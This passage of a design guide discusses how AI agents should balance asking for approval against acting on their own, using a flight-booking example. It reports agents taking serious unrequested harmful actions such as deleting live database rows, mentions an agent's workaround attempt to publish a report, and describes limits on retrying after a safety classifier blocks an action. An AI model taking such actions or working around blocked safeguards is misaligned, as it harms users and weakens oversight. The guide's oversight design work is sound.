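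Having an approval step doesn't reliably prevent harm. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. An action counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. These figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is in ordinary use. Users may also have chosen the two modes for different kinds of work.

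### Asking less without guessing more

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capabilities. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A builder can mix these roles within one task, so the traveller could be a consultant on the date, an approver for the fee and an observer of everything else.

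Interruptions are best reserved for actions that the user can't undo. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked for approval only before these would ask about 8 times per 1,000 actions. This rate will vary by product, and the builder should also require approval for actions that are expensive to undo, such as a $60 flight change. Some boundaries shouldn't depend on the agent's judgement. *Hedwig* (2026), a design for coding agents based on a survey of developers, separates hard limits, which software should enforce every time, from softer preferences about when to involve the user.

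*Hedwig* also proposes using a developer's past responses to reduce unnecessary interruptions. But if a user approves 97% of requests because they have stopped reading them, an agent that learns from those approvals might stop asking when it should. A builder can reduce this risk by having the agent learn from decisions that show attention, such as edits to a plan, and by never letting past responses remove a hard limit.

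Batching questions reduces the number of interruptions. The booking agent can ask for everything it needs in one message before it starts: "Do you mean Friday the 9th or the 16th, and would you prefer the morning or the evening flight?" But it should ask each question before the first step that depends on the answer. The request to spend $60 should come separately, after the traveller has chosen a flight, because a request for approval at the end of a list of preferences is easy to overlook.

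While it waits for an answer, the agent can continue with work that the answer won't affect. The booking agent can look up the fare rules and the hotel's terms for both dates. It shouldn't buy a ticket for the more likely date just because the traveller is slow to reply, and it should never treat silence as approval. If a fare expires at six o'clock, the agent should say so when it asks, and the builder should decide in advance what happens if no answer arrives. For most purchases, the safe default is to buy nothing and tell the traveller that the fare has expired.

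The agent also needs a limit on how long it can look for workarounds, since the attempt to publish the report began as one. In Claude Code's auto mode, Claude can try another approach when the classifier blocks an action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

The agent can record smaller decisions instead of asking about them. For the booking, the log might contain:

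| Assumption | Reason | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller wants an aisle seat | She chose one on her last three flights | She can change it free until check-in |
| The hotel booking stays as it is | She didn't mention it | She can cancel free until 14 October |
| The receipt goes to her work address | The original ticket used it | The agent can send it again |

The agent should show this log when it finishes, starting with the assumption that will become hard to change soonest. Users would give a list of forty trivial entries as little attention as forty permission requests, so the log should leave out anything they would never want to change.

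The builder can also use the log to estimate how many needed questions the agent knowingly skipped, which ordinary usage data don't show. To do this, the builder can show users a sample of logged assumptions and ask which were wrong and which they would have wanted to decide themselves. The estimate leaves out guesses that the agent didn't recognise as guesses, such as when it considered only one date for "next Friday". To find those, someone has to compare a sample of finished tasks, including tasks with nothing in the log, with what the users wanted.
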